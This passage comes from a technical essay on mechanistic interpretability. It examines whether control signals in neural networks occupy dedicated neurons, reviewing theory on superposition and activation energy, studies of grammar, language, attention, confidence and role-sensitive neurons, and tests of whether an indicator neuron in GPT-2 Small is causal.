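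The axes matter because activations can't be negative. Suppose two uncorrelated sources each average 0 and range from −1 to 1. A neuron that carries one of them needs an offset of 1 to avoid going negative, and a neuron that carries their sum needs an offset of 2 if both sources can be −1 at once. The rest of the activation energy is the same either way, so only the squared offsets matter. They total 2² = 4 for the mixed neuron and 1² + 1² = 2 for two separate ones, so separate neurons use less energy. But if each source is always 0 when the other isn't, the sum never falls below −1, so the mixed neuron needs an offset of only 1 and uses less energy than two separate ones.

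The general theorem also allows for correlations. In the best network, every neuron depends on at most one source if and only if

(min w·s)² + Σ_{j≠j′} w_j w_j′ ⟨s_j s_j′⟩ > Σ_j (w_j min s_j)²

for every set of weights w that mixes at least two sources. Here s is the list of sources after subtracting their averages, the minima are taken over the dataset, and the angle brackets mean an average over it. Each source has the sign that puts its lowest value no further from its average than its highest.

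A simpler condition, called range independence, is enough to put the sources on separate neurons. It holds when every pair of sources reaches all four combinations of their minimum and maximum values somewhere in the data. This is weaker than statistical independence because some combinations can be much rarer than others, as long as none is missing. In one test, removing a single data point changed the best network from separate neurons to mixed ones.

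Dorrell and colleagues also trained ReLU networks to find the one bright pixel in an image and report both its region and its position within the region. When region and position were independent, the hidden neurons separated them, but only with penalties on activity and weights. Removing extreme combinations from the data made the neurons mix the two, while removing the diagonal, a more drastic change, did not.

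Even where the theorem applies, it guarantees only that no neuron mixes sources, so one source may still occupy many neurons. If we replace a ReLU neuron with fifty copies and divide each copy's read weights, bias and write weights by √50, the total output, the sum of squared weights and the sum of squared activations all stay the same. Neither the task nor the penalties on these sums therefore favor one neuron over fifty.

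### Do control signals meet these conditions?

The example with c = 0.8 suggests that control signals often have high importance, because an error in one spreads to everything it gates. Some are also frequent. A two-valued switch that is on for between about 21% and 79% of tokens has a kurtosis below 3, and in the squaring model such features never share. A fact relevant to one token in 100,000 has a kurtosis of about 100,000. But many switches are rare. A signal that a closing bracket is due may matter at only a few tokens, and in the theory it has no advantage over an equally rare and important fact.

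Range independence does not separate switches from facts well. Almost any subject can come up in almost any language, so a language switch is probably independent of content in the way the theorem requires. But two unrelated facts are independent in this way too, since a text can involve both, either or neither. The theorem's requirement that a layer have more neurons than sources is what rules out facts. If a layer represents more facts than it has neurons, the theorem does not apply to that layer. Every source counts towards the total, so the theorem does not cover the layer's switches either, even if there are only a few.

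Some switches also fail the range condition. A closing quotation mark can be due only when a quotation is open, so the two signals never occur in the combination "closing mark due, no quotation open". If a quotation is open at 30% of tokens and a closing mark is due at 5%, the inequality fails for a neuron that carries the difference between the two signals. The best network therefore mixes them. One mixed neuron would respond inside a quotation that is not about to end. A researcher could easily interpret that neuron, even though it depends on two sources.

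Language models don't meet the theorem's assumptions in other ways, too. GELU and SiLU allow slightly negative values, gated neurons can have large activations of either sign, and standard training penalises weights but not activations. The two theories therefore make a frequent, influential switch a better candidate for its own neuron than a rare fact, but they don't predict that it will get one.

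### Many gates on the same neurons

Elhage and colleagues hypothesise that trained networks noisily simulate much larger, sparser networks. If so, a gate could have its own neuron in the simulated network but not in the real one. Work on computation in superposition shows how this can happen.

The simplest gate for yes-or-no signals is AND, which lets one signal through only if another is present. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) starts with the obvious construction, which uses one neuron for each AND. The neuron ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) outputs 1 if both inputs are 1 and 0 otherwise. A layer would need 499,500 of these neurons to compute the AND of every pair among 1,000 inputs.

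In their alternative, each neuron reads a random subset of the inputs, again with a bias of −1, so it fires when at least two inputs in its subset are active. A later component recovers the AND of a pair by averaging all the neurons that read both inputs. Suppose ten neurons read inputs 1 and 2, and only one of them also reads input 3. When inputs 1 and 2 are active, all ten output 1 and the average is 1. When inputs 1 and 3 are active, only one fires and the average is 0.1. The errors stay small as long as few inputs are active at once. Even if the m inputs are in superposition, the layer needs only about m^(2/3) neurons, ignoring logarithmic factors.

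Every gate in this layer depends on a nonlinearity, but no neuron is reserved for a single gate. Hänni and colleagues also prove that a linear readout can recover all the pairwise ANDs from a wide enough layer with random weights. They design layers that reduce the errors in many overlapping features at once, so cleaning up a signal does not require reserved neurons either.

In *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, Adler and Shavit (2024) calculate how few neurons m′ gates can share. They construct a network with about √m′ · log m′ neurons and prove that, if each weight has a fixed number of bits, any network needs at least about √(m′ log m′). By these figures, which omit constant factors, a million gates would need thousands or tens of thousands of neurons.

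The paper's construction does treat signals with many readers differently. It defines an input's feature influence as the number of outputs the input can affect, and calls an input heavy if it affects more than m′^(1/4) of the m′ outputs, or about 32 out of a million. When a gate combines two lighter inputs, the network sends both to a set of neurons assigned to that gate. For a heavy input, the network instead assigns a set of neurons to the input and reuses it across gates. Gates that combine a heavy input with a light one need an additional component to detect when two heavy inputs are active, because the interference would otherwise be catastrophic. Even heavy inputs, though, get overlapping sets of neurons in this theory, not single neurons.

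These constructions depend on few inputs being active at once. Adler and Shavit's basic version allows two active inputs, and extending it to v active inputs multiplies the number of neurons by a factor that includes v·2^v, which is 8 for two inputs and 10,240 for ten. A switch that stays on throughout a document counts as one of the active inputs at every token. The objection is therefore weaker for persistent gates than for rare ones, and persistent gates are also the signals that the capacity theory favours.

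Whether training finds such solutions seems to depend on the task and the loss. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Compressed Computation under $L^4$ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, trained a network with 50 neurons to compute the ReLU of each of 100 inputs, with each input active 2% of the time. The network learned half the functions perfectly and ignored the rest when they minimised the average squared error, but it learned all 100 about equally well when they minimised the average fourth power of the error. In that case, each function used 5 to 7 neurons, and each neuron contributed to 10 to 12 functions.

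The fourth-power loss favours sharing because it penalises large errors more heavily than squared error does. One error of 0.4 and four errors of 0.2 have the same sum of squares, but the single error has four times the sum of fourth powers. Every exponent above 2 that was tested produced shared neurons. Language models train on neither loss, so the experiment shows that both outcomes are possible, but not which to expect in a language model.

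Networks can also share neurons when they have enough to avoid it. In *Compressed Computation*, Newgas (2025) trained networks to compute the AND of every pair of inputs. When few inputs were active at once, every neuron contributed to every output, even in networks with one neuron available for each pair. Typically, about three quarters of a neuron's read weights were near 0.1 and the rest were near −0.25. For any pair of inputs, the readout added the responses of some groups of neurons and subtracted those of others, so that they cancelled unless both inputs were active.

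This is the most direct evidence against the idea that a network with enough neurons will give each gate its own neuron. But all the gates in the task matter equally and the readout can use every neuron, so the result doesn't cover cases where one signal controls much more than the others.

Neuroscientists call neurons that respond to several variables mixed selective, and *Make Haste Slowly* (2025) presents a theory of how structured mixed selectivity emerges in ReLU networks. But some apparent mixing may come from the analysis. Dorrell and colleagues trained a network to track three objects whose positions were correlated, and each neuron encoded only one object. A researcher who knew of only two of the objects would see neurons that seemed to respond to both, when they actually encoded the third, because its position was correlated with theirs. A neuron for a switch that nobody has measured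 could look polysemantic for the same reason.

### Separate gate and value directions

The ReLU gate has to combine control and content in one weighted sum. In a gated MLP, a neuron can instead use its gate direction for control and its value direction, the other direction it reads, for content. If the gate value is c, multiplying by c = 0.8 turns (0.8, 0.3) into (0.64, 0.24), whereas the ReLU gate gave (0.4, 0). Both numbers shrink by 20%, and negative content can also pass. An error in the control signal therefore does less damage, which weakens one of the reasons for giving that signal dedicated neurons.

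The gate is still imperfect because SiLU dips to about −0.28 as its input falls below zero, before returning towards zero, so a slightly negative gate reading lets some content through with its sign reversed. Each content number still needs its own neuron, so a control signal that gates a thousand numbers has to appear in a thousand gate directions.

In *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, Gerstner and Schütze (2025) classified the neurons of 12 language models by comparing each neuron's write direction with its gate and value directions. They treated two directions as related if their cosine similarity was above 0.5 or below −0.5.

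| Type of neuron | Write direction and value direction | Write direction and gate direction | Typical effect when the gate is open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enrichment | Similar | Related | Strengthens the signal it detects |
| Depletion | Opposite | Related | Weakens the signal it detects |
| Conditional enrichment | Similar | Unrelated | Strengthens one signal if another is present |
| Conditional depletion | Opposite | Unrelated | Weakens one signal if another is present |
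| Proportional change | Unrelated | Related | Adds or removes the gate's signal in proportion to the value |
| Orthogonal output | Unrelated | Unrelated | Writes something that neither direction detects |

The conditional types most closely resemble the gate in the worked example. In one illustration, the gate direction detects that the next word should be a verb, while the value and write directions both represent the word "review". The neuron strengthens the prediction of "review" only if a verb is expected. Across the 12 models, enrichment neurons dominated the early and middle layers, and later layers tended more towards depletion.

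These categories don't give a count of switches, because Gerstner and Schütze derived them from the weights alone, and an orthogonal-output neuron can also gate content if it writes the result along a new direction. They also found many neurons whose gate and value directions are nearly perpendicular but still seem to represent the same concept, which they call double checking. A neuron can therefore use its two read directions to separate control from content or to check for the same thing twice.

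Even a single gate direction may serve several purposes. In *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026) split the gate directions of randomly chosen neurons in Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B into components, each associated with a small set of words. They tested whether text that matched a component's description activated the neuron more than neutral text did. The success rate averaged 46% to 71%, depending on the layer, compared with 17% to 25% for a random baseline. Removing one component could suppress the neuron's response to matching text while preserving its responses to other text.

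A random sample could easily miss a few neurons that each serve one switch, and the mathematics doesn't rule out such neurons. An MLP layer has to gate at its neurons because that is where its nonlinearity is, but a gate can use many neurons, each of which can also take part in other gates.

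## Which neurons in language models act as switches?

Only experiments on trained networks can show where switches are. Researchers have reported neurons that control grammar, output language, attention and confidence. How they chose those neurons matters as much as what the neurons do, because someone who searches 100,000 neurons for the one that best separates French from English will find one that does it well, even if the model barely uses it and most other switches are very different.

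### Grammatical number in an LSTM

Before transformers, many language models were recurrent networks, which read a text one word at a time and carry a memory from each word to the next. In one common type, the LSTM (long short-term memory), each unit remembers a single number C and updates it at every word t:

C_t = f_t C_{t−1} + i_t C̃_t

Here C̃_t is a candidate new value. The input gate i_t sets how much of it the unit stores, and the forget gate f_t sets how much of the old value the unit keeps. Both gates lie between 0 and 1. A third gate controls how much of the memory the unit passes on. The architecture gives each unit its own gates, so the network switches memory on and off unit by unit.

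*The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models* (Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2019) examines how an LSTM with 1,300 units chooses between "greets" and "greet" after "The boy near the cars". In an ideal unit, the input gate i would scale the new value and the forget gate f would scale the old memory. At "boy", the unit would have i = 1 and f = 0 and store −1 for a singular subject. At "cars", it would have i = 0 and f = 1, so its memory would be 1 × (−1) + 0 × (+1) = −1, unchanged by the plural noun.

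The researchers set each unit to zero in turn and found two that behaved much like this. Without unit 776, accuracy on sentences like "The boys near the car greet" fell from 92% to 48%, about chance. Without unit 988, accuracy on sentences like "The boy near the cars greets" fell from 87% to 54%. Unit 776 mattered only for plural subjects and unit 988 only for singular ones. The search covered every unit rather than starting from a promising candidate, but the sentences came from fixed templates. On a test set of natural sentences, removing unit 776 lowered accuracy from 94% to 75%, while removing unit 988 lowered it by less than 10 points.

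Units 776 and 988 store whether the subject is singular or plural, and unit 1150 is the best candidate for the switch that opens and closes their gates. Lakretz and colleagues found it by training a linear model to predict, from all the units, how many phrases were still open at each word, then examining the units with the largest weights. Unit 1150's activity stays high from the subject to its verb, even across another verb in between, and then drops. While it is high, its connections push the forget gates of both number units towards 1 and their input gates towards 0. These connections were 7 to 16 standard deviations from the average of all connections into those gates.

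The evidence that unit 1150 acts as a switch is less direct than the evidence for the units it controls, 776 and 988. Removing a group of syntax units together reduced accuracy on most of the hard sentence types, but only the removal of 776 or 988 alone consistently brought accuracy down to about chance. The case for 1150 therefore rests mainly on its activity and its connections.

The network also stored grammatical number in a second, more distributed way. Removing any one unit did not hurt performance on easy sentences such as "The boy greets", and the researchers could read the subject's number from the other units for a few words, until the next noun overwrote it. The difference may arise because a unit's gates apply to everything it stores, so a number that must last until the verb can't easily share a unit with information that should change at the next word. If so, the LSTM's unit-by-unit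 gates favour dedicated units for content as well as for control, and the result doesn't carry over directly to transformers, which have no such gated memory.

### French and German text

*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) searched seven Pythia transformers, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, using sparse probing, which trains a classifier to predict a label from at most k neurons. With k = 1, the method finds the single neuron that best predicts the label. For labels such as the language of a speech or the programming language of a file, it found "context neurons", which stay active through most of a passage of one kind. One neuron in the one-billion-parameter model responds to the word "return", a keyword in many programming languages, only in Go code.

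Setting one French neuron to zero in the smallest model, which has about 12,000 neurons, raised the loss (the model's prediction error) on French text by 8% on average. In the largest model, which has about 524,000 neurons, doing the same raised it by only 0.2%. The loss on text in other languages barely rose. A neuron in a large model can therefore be a clean detector without having much effect on the model's predictions. The larger model may spread the detection of French across many neurons, or each of its French neurons may detect a narrower kind of French.

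Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues had expected context features to get their own neurons because these features matter at every token of a passage, which makes interference harmful. This is close to what the capacity theory predicts. They found the opposite arrangement for two-word phrases such as "social security". Each neuron that responded to this phrase also responded to many unrelated ones, but the sum of three of them separated it almost perfectly from everything else observed. However, probing with one neuron favours clean examples, and the researchers emphasise that they cannot prove a neuron has only one meaning. The French neuron also fires on French names in other languages, and a random sample of text could miss other rare triggers.

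These experiments show that the neurons affect predictions, but not whether they gate anything. A German neuron could make common German words more likely, which requires only addition. In *Training Dynamics of Contextual N-Grams in Language Models*, Quirke, Heindrich and colleagues (2023) distinguished between gating and addition for neuron 669 in layer 3 of the smallest Pythia model. The neuron's activity separates German from English text with an F1 score of 0.97 (1 means no false alarms or misses). Fixing it at its average activity on English text raised the model's loss on German text by more than 10%.

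The researchers measured the direct effect by removing the neuron's contribution while keeping the outputs of all later layers fixed. They measured the indirect effect by keeping the contribution and changing the later layers' outputs to what they would have been without it. Both effects were large. The direct effect raised the probability of common German tokens and left common English ones almost unchanged. The indirect effect enabled later neurons to recognise and complete three-token sequences common in German.

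The indirect effect acts as a gate. For example, a later ReLU neuron with a bias of −2 might receive 1.5 from the start of a familiar sequence and 1 from the German neuron, giving an activation of 0.5. Without the German neuron, its input is −0.5 and it outputs zero, even though the sequence is familiar.

This example most closely matches the contrast that needs explaining, because the switch sits on one neuron, while Quirke and colleagues report that the sequences it enables do not line up with individual neurons. They suggest that the gate reduces interference between the many sequences that share neurons by preventing German sequences from activating by accident in English text. But the model learned to predict the sequences before it depended on the German neuron, and adding the gate did not improve those predictions, so they call the gate's formation a mystery.

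Removing the neuron more than doubled the loss on 189 German sequences, but the researchers had chosen sequences on which the neuron mattered, which inflates the effect. They make no claim about German sequences in general. They also found 229 neurons in this model that separated German from English well at some point in training. Most of these did not act as switches, since they had no noticeable effect on predictions in either language.

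### Turning an attention head down

An attention head computes a score for each earlier token and passes the scores through a softmax to set how much it copies from each one. The softmax makes the head's attention always add up to 1, so the head can't attend to nothing, but it can put its attention on the first token, where there is little to copy. Gurnee and colleagues studied GPT-2 models and found that the typical head in GPT-2 Medium copies a vector from the first token that is 19.4 times smaller than the average for other tokens. A later section covers this use of the first token, known as an attention sink.

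If the first token contributed nothing to a head's output, raising the head's attention on it from 20% to 90% would cut the share left for other tokens from 80% to 10%, so the head would copy the same mixture of information at one eighth of the strength. A neuron can cause this by writing along a direction that the head reads as a match for the first token. The researchers scored each neuron by how far its write direction points along that direction.

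They then tested neuron 3594 in layer 4, which scored highest in its layer for one attention head in the next layer. They removed only this neuron's contribution to the head's input. When the neuron had been active, removing its contribution reduced the head's attention to the first token and increased the size of the head's output, which means the neuron turns the head down. They give five more examples of neurons that turn heads down or up.

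Each example pairs one neuron with one head, but the researchers looked for such pairs, and other neurons may also write along the same direction even when a pair scores highly. The score also ignores what activates a neuron, so we know less about what triggers these switches than about what they do. The experiment measured the head's output rather than the model's predictions.

The head's softmax provides the nonlinearity for gating here, not the neuron's activation function. The head responds to a direction in the residual stream, and fifty neurons or another attention head could write along that direction equally well. The need for a nonlinearity therefore doesn't explain why a single neuron writes a strong signal of this kind.

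### Changing confidence without changing the answer

The same problem arises for neurons in the last layer that control a model's confidence. After the last block, GPT-2 rescales the residual stream once more. The unembedding matrix then turns the result into a score for each of 50,257 tokens, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities.

Suppose the final vector is (3, 1, 0), the rescaling divides it by its length, and two candidate tokens receive scores equal to five times the first two coordinates. The length is 3.16, so the scores are 4.74 and 1.58, and the first token's probability is about 96%. If a neuron then adds 4 to the third coordinate, which has zero weight in the unembedding, the length rises to 5.10, the scores fall to 2.94 and 0.98, and the first token's probability drops to about 88%.

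Gurnee and colleagues found what they called an entropy neuron in GPT-2 Medium while looking at neurons with unusually large weights. Training penalises large weights, so a neuron that has them anyway probably does something useful, yet this one had the most uniform direct effect on token scores of any neuron in the model. Increasing its activation made the predictions less certain while mostly preserving the order of the tokens. The name refers to entropy, a measure of how widely a distribution spreads its probability. Another neuron, which writes in nearly the opposite direction, made the predictions more certain.

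*Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) explains how entropy neurons act. In GPT-2 Small, about a dozen of the residual stream's 768 dimensions have almost no direct effect on the scores the unembedding produces, and entropy neurons write almost entirely into those dimensions. The researchers picked six neurons with large weights and little direct effect on the scores. They fixed each at its average activation, first letting the final rescaling respond and then holding it constant. Holding the rescaling constant did not significantly change the effect on the loss for 100 randomly chosen neurons, but it made a large difference for the entropy neurons and removed most of the effect for some of them. The researchers found similar neurons in other models of up to 7 billion parameters, including LLaMA2 7B.

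One of the six, neuron 2378, becomes active when a text repeats itself. The researchers repeated passages of 100 tokens and kept the neuron's activity from rising above its usual level during the repeat. The entropy of the predictions fell by up to 70%, so the neuron had been keeping them from becoming too confident. On ordinary text, it slightly worsens correct predictions and reduces the penalty for confident mistakes. Induction heads, which are attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict whatever followed it, partly drive the neuron's activity. Forcing three of these heads to attend only to the first token brought that activity close to its level on non-repeating text.

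This is a strong case of control by a small group of neurons, because their signal affects every token's score at once and carries almost no information about which token should score highest. The researchers selected the six neurons for fitting this description, so six is not an estimate of how many neurons in GPT-2 Small influence confidence. The nonlinear step, the final rescaling, is again outside the neurons and responds to anything written into the ignored dimensions, whichever neurons write it.

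Stolfo and colleagues also describe token-frequency neurons, which move a model's predictions towards or away from the token frequencies in the training data. One such neuron in a Pythia model with 410 million parameters suppresses common tokens and promotes rare ones, because the model otherwise predicts common tokens more often than they occur. These neurons also affect thousands of tokens at once, but they do it by adding a fixed pattern to the scores. A linear layer could add the same pattern, so a broad effect alone does not make a neuron a gate.

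### Language in larger models

The French and German neurons came from models with at most 6.9 billion parameters. In *Language Arithmetics*, Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues (2025) surveyed 21 languages in four models of 8 to 32 billion parameters, including Llama 3.1 8B. For each neuron, they counted how often it was active on text in each language, converted the counts into shares and calculated their entropy. A neuron that responds only to Japanese and Chinese, and three times as often to Japanese, has an entropy of 0.56, while one that responds equally to all 21 languages has an entropy of 3.04. After filtering out weakly active neurons, they kept the 1% to 5% with the lowest entropy.

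At the 1% level, Llama 3.1 8B had 269 language-specific neurons for French, 284 for German, 681 for Chinese, 1,492 for Tibetan and only 61 for English. Related languages shared many of these neurons. Swedish and Danish, for example, had around 400 each and shared 290. Most language-specific neurons were in the later layers, where the model's intermediate predictions also begin to appear in the target language.

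These counts depend heavily on the cutoff, since at the 5% level French has 1,786 neurons instead of 269. The method also selects neurons only by what they respond to, so it can include neurons that detect a language but don't control anything. To test for control, the researchers asked Llama six simple questions, such as "Where are you from?", in each of the languages. They switched off the neurons for the language of the question, activated those for another language and checked which language the answer was in.

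| How they activated the target language | Success with the top 1% of neurons | Success with the top 5% of neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Add each neuron's average activation on that language | 42.3% | 55.4% |
| Add the difference between average activations on that language and on the other 20 | 40.5% | 51.2% |
| Replace each activation with a fixed value | 35.7% | 42.8% |

When the first language wasn't switched off, the best method succeeded 43.3% of the time. These effects are large for such a crude intervention but fall well short of a reliable switch. The second method, a common way of steering a model along a direction, did almost as well as the first. But its success also varied with the share of neurons selected, so this isn't a clean comparison between neurons and directions. The test checked only the language of the answer, and Gurgurov and colleagues acknowledge that they know little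 about the quality and fluency of the forced answers. They also acknowledge that their focus on isolated neurons could miss a wider circuit.

With its English neurons switched off, the model still answered many English questions in English but answered a few in Spanish, French or Russian. Switching off the French neurons as well moved the replies mainly towards Russian, and doing the same for more languages led to replies in Arabic, Chinese, Thai and Vietnamese. This looks more like a competition in which the next strongest language wins than a single language switch. The single-neuron "language router" in *Leverage Is Not Reach* suggests the opposite, and the next section examines what steering one neuron can show.

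### Willingness to answer

Huang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Role-Sensitive Neurons*, report that prompting a model to play a role mainly changes how willing it is to answer, not what it knows. They used a version of a multiple-choice knowledge test that lets the model abstain, and identified about 0.5% of all neurons that control the shift from abstaining to answering. By intervening on these neurons, they could adjust how often a model abstained. Amplifying the neurons in models that lacked the relevant knowledge produced what they call "unwarranted certainty".

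We would expect a control signal to separate willingness from knowledge, as these neurons do. Huang and colleagues compare the neurons to a gain control, which sets the strength of a signal without changing its content. By transferring the circuits between models, they also found that the circuits come from the initial training on text and that later training to follow instructions only sharpens them.

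But 0.5% can be a lot of neurons. Llama 3.1 8B has 458,752 in its MLP layers, so 0.5% of them would be about 2,300. *DPN-LE* (2026) also reports 0.5% for the neurons that control personality traits in Llama and Qwen models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. It compared activations on 1,000 pairs of texts per trait, one high and one low in the trait, and kept the neurons that passed two thresholds. Groups of this size are a small part of the model, but they are not switches that someone could read from one neuron.

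Other researchers control similar behaviour without choosing neurons. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) took the difference between Gemma 3 27B's activations on questions where it was more confident and those where it was less confident, then added that vector to the model's activations at various strengths. The model abstained 66.5% of the time under the strongest push towards low confidence and 7.0% under the strongest push towards high confidence. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) found two separable directions in Gemma 4 31B that each changed how often it abstained. *What Roles Do System Prompts Really Assign?* (2026) reports that adding a vector for an occupational role raised the rate at which a Qwen model expressed that role from 9.3% to 32.0%, though the effect on a Llama model was weak.

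A few thousand neurons with fixed strengths also define a direction, so these results need not conflict. To show that neurons are the better description, researchers would have to compare the chosen group with equally effective directions that mix all the neurons, since an intervention on the group could succeed under either description.

A successful intervention on a group of neurons does not show that the group is unique. *Faithfulness to Refusal* (Eswar et al., 2026) audited methods for selecting neurons by using the neurons they selected to make models refuse requests. Different methods produced refusal through largely separate sets of weight rows. The paper concludes that any one set is sufficient for refusal but is not its only mechanism. Two research groups could therefore identify mostly different "refusal neurons" in the same model and both succeed in making it refuse.

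### A search that does not start from a behaviour

Every case so far began with a behaviour or a pattern of weights that someone had decided to look for. In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) instead grouped neurons first and then asked what each group did. They ran Llama 3.1 8B on ten million short texts and estimated which neurons most affected each next-token prediction. They then linked neurons that appeared together more often than expected by chance and used an algorithm to divide the linked neurons into groups.

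Their test had two parts. Removing a group had to change the prediction on a new text substantially. Keeping the group had to preserve the prediction when they removed all other neurons in the same layers, except 17 that matter on a large share of all texts. They also checked that the layers themselves mattered to the prediction, since otherwise any group would pass the second part.

One group of six neurons in six layers acts after the word "an" and promotes words that begin with a vowel. Like the neuron that promotes years, it narrows the answer to a type of word without selecting a specific word. Removing the six neurons after "an" changed the model's predictions by a median of 4.99 on a scale called KL divergence, where 0 means that two sets of predictions are identical. For example, the model then continued "Diagnostic services play an" with "crucial" instead of "essential". Removing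 six random neurons usually changed almost nothing. Removing all 86,016 neurons in those layers except the six and four of the generally important neurons changed the predictions by only 0.053.

A researcher who removed neurons one at a time would have missed this group. On a sample of texts where the group passed the test, removing any one member left the average change at 0.06 to 0.07, about the same as with all six. The strongest member could produce most of the effect alone, but two others could replace it. Shilov and colleagues call this redundant voting. Gurnee and colleagues proposed something similar after finding many neurons in GPT-2 that promote or suppress the same kind of token. They suggested that neurons with partly independent errors combine into a more reliable estimate. The averaging calculation predicted this advantage of spreading a switch over several neurons.

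A group of neurons that copies a name from earlier in the text depends critically on one neuron. Removing that neuron raised the average change from 0.05 to 7.37. The same method, applied to the same model, also finds a switch that keeps working when any one of its neurons is removed.

The groups, which had up to 128 neurons, explained the contribution of at least one layer on 10.3% of new texts, compared with 3% for random groups. Those with at most 16 neurons covered 6.7%. The true share could be higher, because the researchers examined only the last token of each text and could have missed mechanisms spread over several tokens. The search was also somewhat biased towards behaviours already known to depend on few neurons, because the researchers added about 500,000 texts that targeted them, although they measured coverage on texts from the general mixture.

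The groups include much more than switches. A language model sorted a large sample of them into categories, but its labels may be wrong, so Shilov and colleagues treat the categories as illustrative. Common phrases such as "each other" accounted for 42.3% of the groups, and suppressing particular tokens for another 19.5%. Grammar accounted for 2.9% of the groups but 15.3% of the texts that the sorted groups explained. One group of eight neurons performs addition and another of 42 performs multiplication, and both determine the answer itself.

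These examples weaken the idea that control is local and content is distributed. Whether a computation is local may depend more on how often the model uses it and how exact the result must be. A small dedicated group of neurons uses up capacity, but that may be worthwhile for a frequent computation in which interference would cause errors. Agreement, closing brackets and addition fit this description, but a fact that comes up once in a million tokens does not. Shilov and colleagues speculate along these lines but did not test the explanation, and they note that frequent behaviours are also easier for their method to find.

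### The sign of an activation

None of these studies changed a language model's activation function to see whether its switches moved. The closest evidence comes from small recurrent networks that neuroscientists train on laboratory tasks, such as remembering a direction or responding to one stimulus and ignoring another. An extra input specifies which task to perform, so the network needs a control signal. In *Task representations in neural networks trained to perform many cognitive tasks*, Yang, Joglekar and colleagues (2019) trained single networks on 20 such tasks. They found that the units could form clusters, each specialised for a process that some of the tasks shared.

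*Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs* (Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo, 2024) linked such clusters to the activation function. Networks reused patterns of activity across tasks, such as one for holding a direction in memory. When the activation function allowed only positive outputs, clusters of units carried these patterns, and removing a cluster impaired performance on only certain tasks.

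An elementwise function can single out individual neurons without restricting outputs to positive values. Tanh, for instance, outputs numbers between −1 and 1. It singles out neurons almost as strictly as GELU does, since the next matrix can compensate only for reordering neurons and reversing their signs. If clusters depend on positive outputs, a privileged basis alone is not enough to produce them. This agrees with the theory of Dorrell and colleagues, in which mixing two signals takes extra energy because activations cannot fall below zero.

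GPT-2 and Pythia use GELU, whose outputs are almost never far below zero, so the argument could apply to their context neurons. It applies less well to Llama and other models with gated MLPs, where a neuron's activation can be large and negative. The six-neuron group for "an" comes from such a model, so small groups of neurons don't need positive outputs to control a prediction.

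## Does a neuron that tracks a switch also do the switching?

A neuron can be active exactly when a switch is on without doing any of the switching. Similarly, the indicator lamp on an electric kettle lights up whenever the water is heating, but the kettle still boils if the bulb fails, and lighting the bulb from a battery doesn't heat the water.

Recording a neuron's activity can show only that it is correlated with the switch. Researchers test whether the neuron is necessary by ablating it, which means setting its activity to zero or to its average, and checking whether the switch stops working. They test whether it is sufficient by steering it, forcing its activity up when the switch would otherwise be off, and checking whether the switch turns on. A kettle's lamp would fail both tests: it is lit whenever the kettle is heating, but removing it wouldn't stop the heating and lighting it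 wouldn't start the heating.

### An indicator in GPT-2 Small

Balogh wrote two papers in 2026 on the last MLP layer of GPT-2 Small. The first, *The Discrete Charm of the MLP*, starts by fitting the best linear approximation to the layer and measuring how far the real output is from it at each token, to find where the layer does something a linear map could not. Neuron 2123 fired on 0.4% of the tokens where the layer was closest to linear and 80.7% of those where it was furthest. Seven other neurons did the reverse, firing on 75% to 99% of the first group and 16% to 26% of the second.

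Balogh then sorted about 500,000 tokens by how many of the seven fired. The last column of the table shows how removing the whole layer changes perplexity, a measure of prediction error. A perplexity of 32 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing evenly among 32 tokens.

| How many of the seven fire | Share of tokens | How often neuron 2123 fires | Length of the layer's output | Rise in perplexity without the layer |
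|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.3% | 94.7% | 194 | 43.3% |
| 2 | 3.8% | 56.5% | 126 | 31.6% |
| 4 | 10.6% | 10.3% | 89 | 19.1% |
| 6 | 29.2% | 1.4% | 76 | 14.7% |
| 7 | 25.9% | 0.5% | 70 | 10.1% |

Balogh's own test contradicts the paper's description of neuron 2123 as an exception handler that triggers the layer's full computation when the seven "consensus" neurons fail to agree. Setting neuron 2123 to zero changed perplexity by less than 0.1%, even on the tokens where it almost always fires. Forcing it on when the seven agreed made no measurable difference either. Balogh therefore calls the neuron "diagnostic, not causal".

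The architecture makes this result unsurprising. All 3,072 neurons in the layer compute their activations at the same time from the same input, so neuron 2123 can't receive input from the other seven or affect any neuron in its own layer. If one neuron fires when some measurement of the input is above 1, and seven others fire when it is below 1, the eight will show this pattern perfectly without affecting one another. Such a neuron in an earlier layer could still control later computation, but this is the last layer, and only the final rescaling and the unembedding follow it.

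### How strong is the correlation?

The correlation itself should be discounted somewhat. Balogh compared the eight neurons with 1,000 random sets that had similar firing rates. The firing rate of neuron 2123 varied by 94.3 percentage points across the eight real neurons, and by at most 53.5 across any random set. But Balogh had picked the real neurons from the whole layer because they differed most between near-linear and nonlinear tokens, and the random sets were not selected this way. A fairer baseline would apply the same search to some other division of the tokens. However, the same analysis found no pattern in an untrained GPT-2, so training created the structure.

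The paper also reports that neuron 2123 and each of the seven are 93% to 98% mutually exclusive, meaning that only one of the two fires on that share of the tokens where at least one does. Firing rates alone can produce figures nearly this high. Neuron 2123 fires on 11.3% of tokens and neuron 2, one of the seven, on 78.3%. Two unrelated neurons with these rates would be 89% exclusive, while the measured figure is 95.7%. Neuron 2 also fires on nearly a third of the tokens where neuron 2123 does, so the pair do not form the hard either-or choice that the paper describes.

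Balogh's claim that the layer makes a binary decision has a similar problem. A classifier given only whether each of eight neurons was on or off identified the most nonlinear quarter of tokens with 79.2% accuracy, compared with 78.8% when given their exact activations. But always guessing that a token was outside that quarter would give 75%, so the neurons gave the classifier little information in either form.

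### Twenty-seven names and a remainder

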